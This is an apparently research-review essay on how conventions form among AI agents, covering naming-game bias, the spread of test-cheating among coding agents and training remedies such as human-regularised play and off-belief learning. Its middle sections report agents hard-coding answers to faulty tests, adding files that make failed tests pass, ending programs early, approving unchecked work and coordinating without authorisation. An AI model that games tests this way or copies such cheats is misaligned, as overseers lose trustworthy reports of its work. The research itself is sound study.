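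The reply's argument from committed agents is less convincing. The argument is that models following a remembered script would have kept the established name. But a model could just as well remember that players win coordination games by matching their partners' previous choices, and such a model would switch names when enough partners did.

Barrie and Törnberg are probably right that the models have learned how to play, but this does not explain the collective bias. For designers, it may not matter where the models learned this. Agents in a real system will have been trained on the same texts, and as a group they may still choose something that no single agent would have favoured.

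Agents may also agree without influencing one another much, so a shared habit can be mistaken for negotiation. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran naming games with open models and first gave every agent the list of names in the same order. Groups agreed quickly, largely because copies of a model favoured the same names from the outset. When each agent got the list in its own random order, seven of eight models still formed conventions reliably but took one and a half to two and a half times as long, and the eighth no longer formed them reliably. Ashery and colleagues and Flint and colleagues had shuffled their lists from the start, so this flaw does not explain their results.

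### If the outcome is always the same, is it a convention?

Conventions are supposed to be arbitrary, but *In Search of Machine Normativity* argues that those of very large groups of language models are not. It counts a regularity as a norm only if similar groups, starting from similar conditions, can end up with different regularities. Above Flint and colleagues' size threshold, every group that agrees ends on the same word. The paper calls this "social scaffolding", meaning that the agents influence one another but the way they interact allows only one result. A second word that would be stable does not count as an alternative if no group ever reaches it from the usual starting point.

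Lewis's definition is less demanding. It requires that people would keep to the other regularity if the population already followed it, however unlikely the population was to get there. By that standard, "African" is still a convention in a large GPT-4o group, because agreement on "White" would also last. It is doubtful that "African" is a convention in a large Llama group, because agreement on "White" would not last there.

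Lewis's version is more useful for identifying convention capture. Designers can sometimes put a group into a state it would never reach on its own, and they need to know whether it would stay there.

### What was lost?

The naming game meets two of the three tests for convention capture by design. Once a group agrees on a word, using it is each agent's best reply, and an agent that switched alone would get −50 points instead of 100 because it would no longer match the others. The game fails the third test because the whole task is to match, so no other word would serve the designers better. Flint and colleagues do not claim otherwise. Quadir explains in a 2026 announcement for City St George's, University of London, that the bias they measure is a mismatch between single agents' preferences and the group's choice, and that they do not present it as a departure from human values.

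These groups lose neutrality between the options, which could matter to some designers. If a company ran 1,000 separate groups of GPT-4o agents, each large enough to be predictable, all 1,000 would settle on "African", even though tests of single agents had suggested something close to an even split. This would be a serious fault if the words stood for applicants or suppliers. Even when they are only words, the result shows that tests of single agents can miss a group's bias.

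The experiments are also very different from most real uses of language models. Flint and colleagues had the models answer first and give reasons afterwards, so that the wording of the reasons would not influence the choice. Models that reason before answering might react to their history more evenly, or develop different biases.

A closer test of convention capture would make one word better than the other. Ashery and colleagues suggest unequal payoffs as a subject for later work. If matching on one word earned 120 points and matching on the other still earned 100, with the same penalty of 50 for a mismatch, an agent would do best to choose the better word only once about 47% of its partners used it. A group that had already agreed on the worse word would have good reason to keep using it, and lopsided reactions like those of Llama 3.1 could be enough to make the group settle on that word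 in the first place.

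## Do AI agents take up rule-breaking from one another?

In the naming game, any winning word is fine for the designers, but it is a problem if a group of coding agents learns to cheat on its tests. Vaid studied how this kind of cheating spreads in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, fixing each experiment's design and predictions in writing before it began.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. For example, if the task was to add two numbers, the test might expect 2 + 3 to make 6. An agent could pass only by writing code that recognised this input and returned 6. The instructions forbade this, along with changing or bypassing the tests, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or report the faulty test.

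Most of the experiments used the model GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

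The difference between 94% and 4% probably overstates the effect of seeing a cheat. The members of each live team apparently all worked on the same problem, and a problem that made one agent more likely to cheat would make its teammates more likely to cheat too. In a later experiment, Vaid wrote the records in advance, so what an agent saw no longer depended on its team. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%. GPT-4.1 cheated 86% of the time with one accepted cheat in view and 9% with none, while GPT-5.6 Terra cheated 58% and 17% of the time.

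A third of the agents in teams cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and they had no teammate's example to follow. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions that told agents the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. Agents working alone with that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 for agents in teams with an empty record and without the sentence.

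### Labels, reviewers and warnings

Vaid then kept the cheat in the record and changed what accompanied it. These results for GPT-5.6 Luna come from several experiments:

| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| A cheat labelled "accepted" | 96% |
| The same, with a line reporting that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat with no label | 64% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged | 34% |
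| An accepted cheat and a teammate's warning | 82% |
| An unlabelled cheat and a teammate's warning | 21% |

In the line about the audit, agents also read that the cheater had been penalised, yet two-thirds of them cheated. The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it there cheated. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected cheats would stop the copying.

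Warnings from an honest agent, which named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, worked much better before the system had accepted the cheat. In an experiment without labels, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. That number fell to 12 with one warning and to 2 with two. Where the warning appeared also mattered. When an honest agent explained in the record, above its own code, why it had stopped, 78 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 81 of 84 without the note. A message from the cheater recommending the cheat also made no difference.

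### Permission or method?

A teammate's accepted cheat could influence an agent by suggesting that the system tolerates cheating, or simply by providing code that works. Vaid considers both explanations.

The effect of the labels supports the first explanation, since the code was the same whether the record labelled it accepted or rejected. Agents also often said they copied the code because it had been accepted. One wrote that "past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable". Written reasoning can leave out what caused a choice, so Vaid also examined the internal activity of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. On a scale where 0 corresponds to working alone and 1 to being told that cheating is allowed, agents that saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49, and those that saw the same cheat without labels scored 0.35. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap, so this is only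 weak support.

Permission can't be the whole explanation, because many agents copied cheats that had no label or that a reviewer had rejected. The cheat was also the only code on display that passed, since every honest solution failed. Whether the cheat seemed to come from a teammate mattered fairly little. All 84 agents cheated when the record presented an accepted cheat as a teammate's work, and 72 of 84 still did when it presented the same cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt.

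But the agents hardly needed to be shown how to cheat. Almost half of those working alone cheated after reading the sentence about acceptance, which contains no code. A teammate's cheat may therefore do more to remind agents that cheating is an option than to teach them how. The experiments don't separate this explanation from the others.

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of permission. Twelve models had to buy toner for a company. Their instructions mentioned an environmental regulation, and suppliers with the relevant certificate charged nearly twice as much as the others. Any model can pick the cheaper supplier, so the models had no method to learn from another buyer's example. When told that another company had been fined, Grok 4.1 Fast complied 92% of the time instead of 8%, and Gemini 3 Flash 80% instead of 12%. News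 that another company had escaped an audit had a smaller effect, significantly reducing compliance in only two models, by 41 points in Nemotron 3 Super and 28 in Grok.

News that someone else avoided a fine can lead some models to break a rule, though most of the models tested did not react strongly to it. The news may have made a fine seem less likely rather than made rule-breaking seem more acceptable.

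### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test whether cheating by one agent could spread through a large organisation. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, with no labels. In every network, one planted agent cheated in each round and 64 planted agents always submitted correct code.

On one programming problem, 11% of the agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30% did three rounds later. When the honest planted agents posted warnings, 12% cheated at that later point. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while those with none cheated 2% of the time.

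Some of this cheating was not copied. Each network had 191 agents that were not planted, so 11% is about 21 agents, but the planted cheater had only six neighbours, so most of the first agents to cheat can't have seen another agent do it. In Vaid's follow-up experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates whose code had failed, compared with none of those that saw an empty record. Evidence that honesty doesn't work may therefore be enough to start the cheating that others then copy.

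Agents built on the same model also tend to make the same choices independently. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a project in which 30 agents started building a game at the same moment. Eighteen of them created a branch of the code with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". A researcher who arrived later might have mistaken the shared name for a team convention.

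*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) encountered this problem in a randomised experiment in which three agents worked in a team with a fourth that openly cheated. 86% of GPT-5.6 Sol agents and 68% of Kimi agents had written the expected answer into their code before the fourth agent sent any message, because their first test run already passed a test that contradicted another. The figure was 20% for DeepSeek and Qwen, 3% for Gemini and zero for Claude.

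The study found no clear evidence that the other three agents influenced one another, but it had little chance of finding any, because any of them posted a message in only 9 of the 140 teams with a cheating member. Some agents still justified cheating by calling it "the team norm", so an agent's claim to be following its group is poor evidence that the group caused its behaviour.

### Which models copy?

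Every OpenAI model that Vaid tested cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, and so did two small open models. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases, even when it could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found a different order in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. (This is not the group that developed other-play.) To produce agents that cheated habitually, they first gave small open models invented documents about weaknesses in a testing program, then trained them by reinforcement learning on hard programming problems, with a reward for passing the tests. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B learned to add a file that made failed tests count as passes, and Gemma 3 12B usually ended the program before the tests could fail.

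The researchers then gave other models up to ten of these agents' passing submissions as examples from teammates. The examples solved other tasks, so the new agents could not simply copy an answer. If an agent's first attempt failed, it could revise its code for up to eight rounds. The table shows how often agents cheated after seeing ten submissions from the Qwen agent. The last column covers only the tasks on which the first attempt had failed:

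| Model | Cheated at the first attempt | Cheated while revising a failed attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 19% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 25% |

On first attempts, GPT-5.5 seemed almost never to copy cheating, and Claude Opus 4.7 seemed to copy it most often. After failing, GPT-5.5 cheated on a quarter of its remaining tasks, a higher rate than Opus 4.7's, though Opus 4.7 had already passed most of its tasks by cheating on the first attempt.

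Adoption also depended on the form of the cheat. Opus 4.7 adopted Gemma's trick only 19% of the time after ten examples. Hu and colleagues suggest that Qwen's extra file looked like an ordinary testing tool that a programmer might reuse, while Gemma's command to stop the program had no obvious use in solving the problem. This fits the idea that agents pick up methods, and are more likely to if the method looks legitimate.

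These results don't contradict Vaid's, because no model was tested in both studies on whether it would copy a teammate. Vaid's agents also had an explicit rule against cheating, while the instructions that Hu and colleagues gave to the new agents did not mention it. Hu and colleagues' problems also had honest solutions. An agent might copy a trick unless it has been told not to, so neither study supports a general ranking of companies or models.

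Hu and colleagues point out that a low rate can mean a model cannot carry out the trick. Inability would not explain Claude Opus 5.5's behaviour in Vaid's experiment, because an agent that reports a faulty test has understood the situation.

### Does the cheating last?

Vaid tested whether the effect persisted by giving agents a second problem with an empty record. When the second problem came in the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second. Among agents whose record had been empty both times, 32% did.

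The first problem was still in the conversation, though, so the agents could reread the accepted cheat and their own response to it. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. With 168 agents in each condition, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in five. The habit seems to have depended mostly on what the agents could still read, which is plausible because nothing in these experiments changed the models.

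Vaid also reports that none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem in the networks. These agents were probably in separate networks where the planted cheat never spread, rather than agents that had cheated on one problem and then moved to another. Each network agent worked on only one problem, and the count includes each agent once per round. Four networks of 191 agents each would produce 3,056 submissions in four rounds, almost exactly the number reported. If that is right, the result shows that the spread of cheating depends heavily on the problem, but not whether agents that have started cheating would stop.

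A cheat can also outlast the agents that introduced it if others pass it on. Hu and colleagues built chains of six agents in which each agent saw passing submissions only from the one before it. The original cheater supplied examples to the first agent and then left. When the chains worked on all the tasks, honest solutions generally displaced the cheats. On tasks that the model usually failed, cheating persisted in several chains and increased with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

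Their mathematical model explains the difference. Suppose that each agent sees *k* passing submissions, and that a small share *x* of all those available are cheats. The share of cheats among the next agent's passing submissions is then approximately *R* × *x*, where

*R* = *k* × θ₁ / *u*₀.

Here θ₁ is the chance that an agent cheats after seeing exactly one cheat among its examples, and *u*₀ is the chance that it passes without cheating after seeing none. Cheating grows from a low level if *R* is above 1 and dies out if *R* is below 1.

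Suppose an agent sees five examples and cheats 10% of the time if one of them is a cheat. If it can solve 40% of its tasks honestly, *R* is 5 × 0.1 / 0.4 = 1.25. A 2% share of cheats becomes about 2.5% in the next agent's passing work, then about 3.1% in the work of the agent after that. If the agent can solve 80% of its tasks honestly, *R* is 0.625, and the same 2% shrinks to about 1.25%. Both agents are equally likely to cheat after seeing a cheat, but the second produces more honest solutions, so cheats make up a smaller share of the work that later agents see.

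The model assumes that agents never cheat without an example, but Vaid's agents did. It still suggests why cheating spread so easily among them. No honest program could pass the faulty test, so *u*₀ was zero, and a library of accepted work on such a problem could contain only cheats.

In the Gemini chains, the cheats also changed from one agent to the next. The first cheats were bare commands to end the program. Later agents hid the command in otherwise normal code and added comments to justify it, and these justifications became more frequent and more persuasive along the chain. Some models cheated more after seeing the sixth agent's code than after seeing the original cheater's. The open model Qwen3-235B cheated 87% of the time after seeing ten of the sixth agent's submissions, compared with 16% after seeing ten from the Gemma agent that had started the chain.

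### What would an honest agent lose?

Of the experiments on language models described so far, Vaid's show the clearest loss to the designers' objective. The designers had forbidden the behaviour in writing, and Claude Opus 5.5 demonstrated 84 times that a better alternative was available.

The experiments do not meet the remaining condition for convention capture, which is that agents keep the habit because it makes them compatible with one another. Each agent worked on a private copy of the task, and its label depended only on its own code. The faulty test would have rejected the work of an agent that reported the fault, whether or not its teammates cheated. The two shorthand writers could have gained by switching to English together once their reward was repaired, but Vaid's agents would have gained nothing by all becoming honest at once, because the test would have rejected all of them.

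Teammates also could not enforce the habit in the way that agents enforced the taboo on a harmless berry. *In Search of Machine Normativity* makes a related point about experiments in which language models shift their answers towards those of a group. Five of six models did so more readily under social pressure, for example if the vote was public or the other members were colleagues they would keep working with. People have reason to care about such things because colleagues can make their lives easier or harder, but in these experiments no other agent could affect what a model gained or lost by agreeing. The paper argues that letting agents reward or punish disagreement would supply what was missing.

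Shared code could also give agents a reason to keep following a bad practice. Suppose one agent's function wrongly returns 6 for 2 + 3, and its teammates then write programs and tests that rely on that answer. An agent that corrected the function alone would break everyone else's work and might have its change rejected, even though the whole team could easily switch to 5 together. Cheating that began as a way past one faulty test would then be a convention in the full sense. Neither Vaid nor Hu and colleagues tested this, because their agents' programs did not depend on one another.

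Agents that depend on each other more closely have also broken rules. Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) report in *PROVE* that agents that repeatedly check each other's work can come to approve it without the required evidence. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents in an OpenAI evaluation communicated and acted together without authorisation, but does not show how they acquired that behaviour.

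## What keeps conventions tied to the designers' objective?

Agents that learn only from one another have little reason to leave a shared convention, however badly it serves their designers. The remedies researchers have tried supply a reason from outside the group. Designers can add records of human behaviour to the training, require agents to interpret each other's actions literally, train them with partners that have other habits, or give them a written convention.

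### A penalty for leaving human behaviour

The most direct remedy deducts points for behaving unlike a person. Designers first train a network to imitate human play, then train the agent to maximise

reward − λ × D_KL(π ‖ τ).

Here π is the agent's strategy, τ is the imitator's strategy, and λ is the weight of the penalty. D_KL, the divergence between the two strategies, is large when the agent often does things that people rarely do. If the agent always takes an action that people take with probability *p*, D_KL equals ln(1/*p*).

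Suppose a private code scores 2 points more than ordinary language before the penalty, and its divergence is 5, roughly what results from always sending a message that people would send 0.7% of the time. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.5 points, so the code still scores higher. It scores lower once λ exceeds 2/5, or 0.4. At 0.5, for example, the penalty is 2.5 points.

A penalty weight large enough to prevent a bad convention may be too small to remove one that has already formed. The two shorthand writers earn 9 each with shorthand, 7 each with English, and nothing if they differ. If shorthand has a divergence of 5 and English has none, English is the better convention for both agents once λ exceeds 0.4. But an agent that switches to English alone earns 0, so it keeps using shorthand until λ exceeds 1.8, where the penalty is greater than 9. Between these two weights, agents using English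 gain nothing by switching to shorthand together, but a pair already using shorthand will keep using it. Designers therefore have good reason to apply the penalty from the start of training.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tested the penalty with human players. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player can rarely win without help from others. In the no-press version, players cannot talk, so they can signal their intentions only through their moves. An earlier program, DORA, learned this version entirely by self-play. It was superhuman in a two-player version, but in the full game it played poorly with anyone except copies of itself.

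The new program, Diplodocus, also learned by self-play, but with the penalty applied throughout. In training, each player had a randomly drawn λ, to represent people who follow common habits to different degrees. When Diplodocus chose its own moves, it used a λ of only 0.0001 on most turns. It therefore treated the other players as largely human-like but was almost free to pick the strongest reply.

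The researchers ran a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had six people and one program, and nobody knew which player was the program. Four programs played 50 games each. An average player would score one-seventh, or 14.3%.

| Program | How it learned | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with the penalty, higher weights | 27% | 1 |
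| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with the penalty, lower weights | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Best reply to a human imitator | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% | 32 |

The standard errors are 3 or 4 points, so the tournament does not prove that Diplodocus is better than BRBot or the best people, as Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge. But Diplodocus's lead over DORA is more than twice the standard error of the difference. Diplomacy players are also rivals, so some of DORA's losses may reflect weak play in unfamiliar positions rather than clashing conventions.

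A version that began as a human imitator and then trained without the penalty gradually moved away from human play, so starting from human play was not enough by itself to keep the program close to it. In a separate set of games among programs, this version scored 15%, compared with 28% and 29% for the two versions of Diplodocus.

The penalty needs a record of people doing the task, which designers of a new system may not have. Dizdarević and colleagues call for better ways of using limited human data even in Hanabi, a game that many people play online. The penalty also applies only to the behaviour it measures. "Mike has a hat" is a sentence people would write, so a penalty on the speaker's messages would not stop two agents from giving that sentence an extra meaning. To detect this, designers would also have to compare the listener's choices with those of human listeners.

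### Alternating imitation with self-play

Human data can also serve as training examples. In *On the Interaction between Supervision and Self-Play in Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020) use the term "supervised self-play" for methods that train an agent both to imitate human examples and to earn more reward with a partner. They tested several schedules for these two kinds of training in two games, one about describing objects and one about picking one of ten pictures from an English description.

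Agents learned best from a limited number of human examples when they saw all of them before any self-play. A game with ten words for ten kinds of object shows why. Suppose self-play comes first and the agents settle on word 7 for "circle". Human examples then teach them that word 1 means "circle", but word 7 still means "circle" too, and the kind of object word 1 used to name no longer has a word. If the human examples come first, the agents only have to find meanings for the remaining words during self-play, and the meanings already taken narrow the choice.

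Self-play can still undo what the agents learned from people. In the picture game, most rounds of self-play made the agents worse at English, but the next round of imitation raised their performance above its earlier level. Alternating the two therefore worked much better than imitating people first and using only self-play afterwards. Lowe and colleagues improved the results further by training 50 agents from different random starting points and teaching one new agent to imitate them all, so that habits peculiar to one run had less influence on it.

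Seeded iterated learning uses human data only at the start. It comes from Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, and begins with a sender and a receiver that have learned a human language. Each round has four steps:

1. Copy both agents. The copies are the teachers and the originals are the students.
2. Train the teachers together for a short time to raise their reward.
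3. Have the teacher sender write messages, and train the student sender to imitate them for a limited number of steps.
4. Train the student receiver to act on the student sender's messages. The students then start the next round.

Because the student has so little time to imitate, it picks up regular patterns more easily than isolated oddities. Lu and colleagues checked this with a separate language model, which usually scored the student's English as more plausible than the teacher's.

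They tested the method in the French–English–German translation game. The scores are changes in BLEU points from the start of joint training:

| Training | German | English |
|---|---|---|
| Only the second agent learns | +5.3 | 0 |
| Both learn, no constraint | +11.3 | −10.2 |
| Seeded iterated learning | +12.6 | about 0 |

Seeded iterated learning kept the English intact and produced the best German. Supervised self-play with a low weight on imitation improved the German by 11.8 points, but the English drifted. With a weight 50 times as high, it preserved the English but scored 3.6 points lower on German than seeded iterated learning.

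The drift returned when the researchers switched from seeded iterated learning to ordinary joint training. They tried switching after 20,000, 40,000 and 60,000 steps, and each time the English score fell sharply while the German score kept rising. Seeded iterated learning had kept the agents using English without removing their incentive to drift from it, so designers would have to keep applying the method for as long as the agents learn. The agents also continued to misuse rare words.

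*Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up by the same group, reports that supervised self-play can collapse late in training and that agents trained by seeded iterated learning fit human text less well. Combining the two methods reduced both problems in the translation game.

### Holding agents to literal meaning

Designers don't need human data if they only want agents to stop reading private meanings into each other's actions. Other-play prevents some private codes by relabelling equivalent options at random, but it needs a list of the game's symmetries and misses codes that don't depend on labels. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) instead changes how agents interpret past actions.

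The designers first fix a baseline strategy, π₀, which usually picks moves at random. When an agent works out what its partner's past moves reveal, it treats them as if π₀ had made them. It then chooses the action with the best expected result if everyone uses the new strategy, π₁, from that point on. The value of having seen a history *h* is

V(*h*) = E[V^π₁(*s*)], with *s* drawn from B_π₀(*h*).

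B_π₀(*h*) gives the probability of each possible true situation *s* if π₀ had made all the past moves. V^π₁(*s*) is the reward the agents can expect from *s* onwards if they all follow π₁.

The cat-and-dog game, where Bob's guess wins or loses 10 points, shows what this does. Besides using the light or paying 5 points to remove the wall, Alice can quit for 1 point, and Bob can quit for 0.5. A random player would switch on the light with the same probability *q* for either animal, so when Bob sees the light, the probability of a cat is

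0.5*q* / (0.5*q* + 0.5*q*) = 0.5.

A guess is worth 0 on average, so Bob does better by quitting. For Alice, using the light is worth 0.5, quitting is worth 1, and removing the wall is worth 10 − 5 = 5, so she removes the wall. The agents from all ten off-belief runs learned to do this and earned 5 when paired with each other. Ordinary self-play agents earned 10 in about half of the pairings between runs and −10 in the rest.

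Hu and colleagues proved that each baseline leads to exactly one strategy, provided that agents take turns and choose with a little randomness. Separate runs should therefore produce the same strategy. The designers can then use π₁ as the baseline for a second level, whose agents interpret a hint as coming from a player that shares useful facts. Each further level adds a step of inference, so conventions return, but they should be the same in every run.

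The researchers tested the method in two-player Hanabi. The partners included agents from other runs, one agent that preferred to hint numbers, one that preferred to hint colours, and one that imitated people.

| Agent | With itself | With other runs | With number hinter | With colour hinter | With human imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
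| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

The number hinter was one of the other-play agents, which explains why other-play scored 22.81 with it. With the other unfamiliar partners, even level 1 agents did far better than other-play. They knew both the colour and the number of more than 60% of the cards they played.

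The method needs a simulator that can restart the game from imagined situations, and it doesn't guarantee that the agents' conventions will match people's. When Chirra and colleagues paired level 4 agents with the bot that uses the H-group conventions, the pairs averaged only 5.19. Agents from different runs of a newer, six-level version of the method averaged 24.32 together, slightly more than the older agents. But with bots trained on human games, the newer agents averaged 14.92, compared with 19.70 for the older ones.

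### Training with varied partners

A private code is less useful to an agent that must work with many partners. In the signalling game where three agents all played with each other, for example, they came to share meanings. Designers of larger systems must decide which partners to add.

One answer comes from k-level reasoning, a theory of how people think about each other in games. A level 0 player moves at random, and a player at each higher level makes the best reply to the level below. Unlike off-belief learning, k-level reasoning assumes that the partner's future moves also come from the level below. In the cat-and-dog game, a level 1 Alice quits for 1 point, because a random Bob would not use what he saw if she removed the wall.

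Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) found in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that the order of training matters a great deal. When they trained one level at a time, level 5 agents averaged 22.77 points with the level 4 agent they had trained with, but 17.04 with level 4 agents from other runs. They also lost about 20% of games early with the new partners, compared with 0.4% with the familiar one. Each level had adapted to the exact habits of the level below, so private codes had developed even in a hierarchy that began with random play.

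Training all the levels at the same time almost removed the problem. Agents then averaged 23.47 with the familiar partner and 23.16 with the new ones. The partner kept changing during training and was fairly random for much of it, so an agent could not rely on a code that worked with only one version of its partner.

Cui and colleagues also trained an agent to play well with every level. It averaged 23.40 with itself, 23.29 with agents from other training runs and 16.59 with the human imitator. They call the last figure the best result so far because they measured 16.00 for level 4 off-belief agents. However, Hu and colleagues had reported 16.76, so the two methods are about equal on this test. K-level training needs neither human data nor a list of symmetries, but its agents still scored about 6 or 7 points less with unfamiliar kinds of partner than with each other.

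In these hierarchies, no agent ever has to persuade a partner to adopt something better. ConventionPlay, which Sriraman and colleagues introduced in October 2026, trains agents to do this. The first step is to find out which conventions exist. The designers train a population of agents by self-play, pair every agent with every other, and put the scores in a matrix. A small example might look like this:

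| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **B** | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| **D** | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

A and B have identical rows, as do C and D, so there are two conventions, worth 10 and 6. Real scores are less tidy, and the researchers tried two ways of sorting them. One groups agents whose rows are similar. The other looks for an approximation

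X ≈ ZWZᵀ,

where X is the matrix of scores, Z records how strongly each agent belongs to each convention, and W lists what each convention earns. In the example, A and B belong fully to the first convention, C and D belong fully to the second, and W contains 10 and 6. Both techniques require the designers to choose the number of conventions in advance.

The designers then train a second set of agents, each of which can follow several conventions but not all of them. The final agent trains with both sets. Some of its partners never change their convention and others switch if it takes the lead, so it learns to try a better convention first and adopt the partner's if the partner doesn't follow.

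Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many partners can adapt. Suppose the shorthand writers exchange messages for 20 rounds after the designers have added the 5-point bonus for English. An agent that keeps to shorthand earns 9 points a round, or 180 in total. An agent that tries English for the first four rounds earns 5 points in each. If its partner then switches to English, the agent earns 12 points in each remaining round, for a total of 4 × 5 + 16 × 12 = 212. If the partner never switches, the agent returns to shorthand and its total is 4 × 5 + 16 × 9 = 164. Trying English therefore gains 32 points or loses 16, so it raises the expected total if more than a third of partners would switch.

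Sriraman and colleagues found the same pattern in three games, including one in which two agents repeatedly had to choose the same action as each other. When the conventions were worth different amounts, ConventionPlay gained 10–50% with partners that could adapt and lost 0–5% with partners that could not. With a partner fixed on the worst convention, it tried something else for three to six rounds before conforming, while most other methods conformed within three. In a manufacturing game, agents trained by the other methods often got stuck because each waited for its partner to commit first.

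This remedy comes closer than the others to escaping convention capture, because the agent deliberately gives up reward for a while to move its partner to a better convention. The agent can do this only if the better convention already appears in the training population and the partner has learned to follow it. The researchers tested only two-agent games with a few conventions.

### Putting the convention in writing

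Designers can give language-model agents a rule or a convention in words. Hayler and colleagues wrote principles against arbitrary signals for language models. These lowered the failure rate in six of nine small games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five of nine for GPT-5.2. The principles helped much less when models wrote complete programs instead of choosing one action at a time.

The researchers then had GPT-5.4 revise the principles repeatedly and kept versions that improved coordination. The resulting text was about two-thirds shorter than the hand-written one and worked better for Grok. It recommends actions that would "still be reasonable under several plausible partner interpretations", which is similar to the idea behind off-belief learning.

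Chirra and colleagues instead trained self-play agents toward a particular convention, using the program that GPT-6 Astra wrote from a description of the H-group conventions. They added a training term that rewarded the agents for matching the program's moves. This works like the penalty in Diplomacy, with the program in place of a model that imitates humans. Networks trained with the extra term averaged 21.97 when paired with the H-group bot, compared with 4.41 for networks trained the same way without it. The bot scores 21.05 with itself.

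A written description does not capture everything people do. It helped the programs from all four language models play with the H-group bot, but two models' programs did slightly better and two did slightly worse with bots trained on human games.

Honest teammates warned Vaid's coding agents, but the warnings did little once the system had accepted a cheat. Unlike those warnings, designers' instructions come from outside the group.

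Researchers have tested few of the other remedies on language models. Developers often penalise a language model for departing from an earlier model's behaviour when they train it alone, but that does not show how well such penalties work when two models learn together. The experiments on supervised self-play, seeded iterated learning, off-belief learning, k-level reasoning and ConventionPlay described here all used much smaller networks. Hayler and colleagues suggest adapting ideas from off-belief learning to train language models, but have not yet done so.

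### Does it cost too much to suppress conventions?

Conventions let agents do things they could not do otherwise, so a method that removes them can leave a group worse off. For example, two drivers might each have to choose left or right without seeing the other's choice. Off-belief learning applies here if it treats the drivers as choosing one after the other. The second driver treats the first one's choice as random, so neither side looks better, and both drivers end up choosing at random. They match half the time, whereas even an arbitrary convention would make them match every time.

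Even when literal play is safe, it can earn less than a shared convention. In the cat-and-dog game, literal play means removing the wall, which earns 5, but two agents that agree on what the light means earn 10. If a share *q* of Alice's partners read the light as she does and the rest read it the opposite way, using the light earns 10*q* − 10(1 − *q*) on average, which is more than 5 only if *q* exceeds 75%. An agent should therefore use the light if it always works with the same team, but remove the wall if it often meets strangers.

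Hayler and colleagues point out that off-belief learning would have the same drawback as their written principles, because it ignores any convention that partners establish during a game. They consider this better than having agents depend on a convention that their partners don't share. That seems right when a failure has serious consequences, but it is a poor reason to give up conventions in a team whose members never change.

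In reply to the objection, designers can choose among conventions without suppressing them all. The Hanabi scores measure how much difference this makes. The first three rows compare each method with other-play, using the human imitator from Hu and colleagues and Cui and colleagues. The last row compares high-entropy self-play with and without GPT-6 Astra's program, using Chirra and colleagues' scores for play with bots trained on human games.

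| Method | Change in score with itself | Change in score with human-like partner |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | −3.22 | +5.01 |
| Best reply to all k-levels | −0.74 | +8.04 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | −0.04 | +8.21 |
| Self-play guided by a written convention | −0.20 | +10.11 |

Only level 1 of off-belief learning, which uses no conventions, loses many points. The other methods allow conventions but influence which ones emerge, and they lose less than a point while gaining more than that with human-like partners. In the translation game, too, seeded iterated learning kept the English and improved the German, although supervised self-play improved one only by making the other worse.

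Sriraman and colleagues argue that people often settle on conventions for personal or historical reasons, so an agent that avoids arbitrary conventions will still fail with them. They think the agent should instead learn to work with whatever convention its partner uses. In their experiments, looking for a better convention reduced performance by up to 5% with partners that cannot change.

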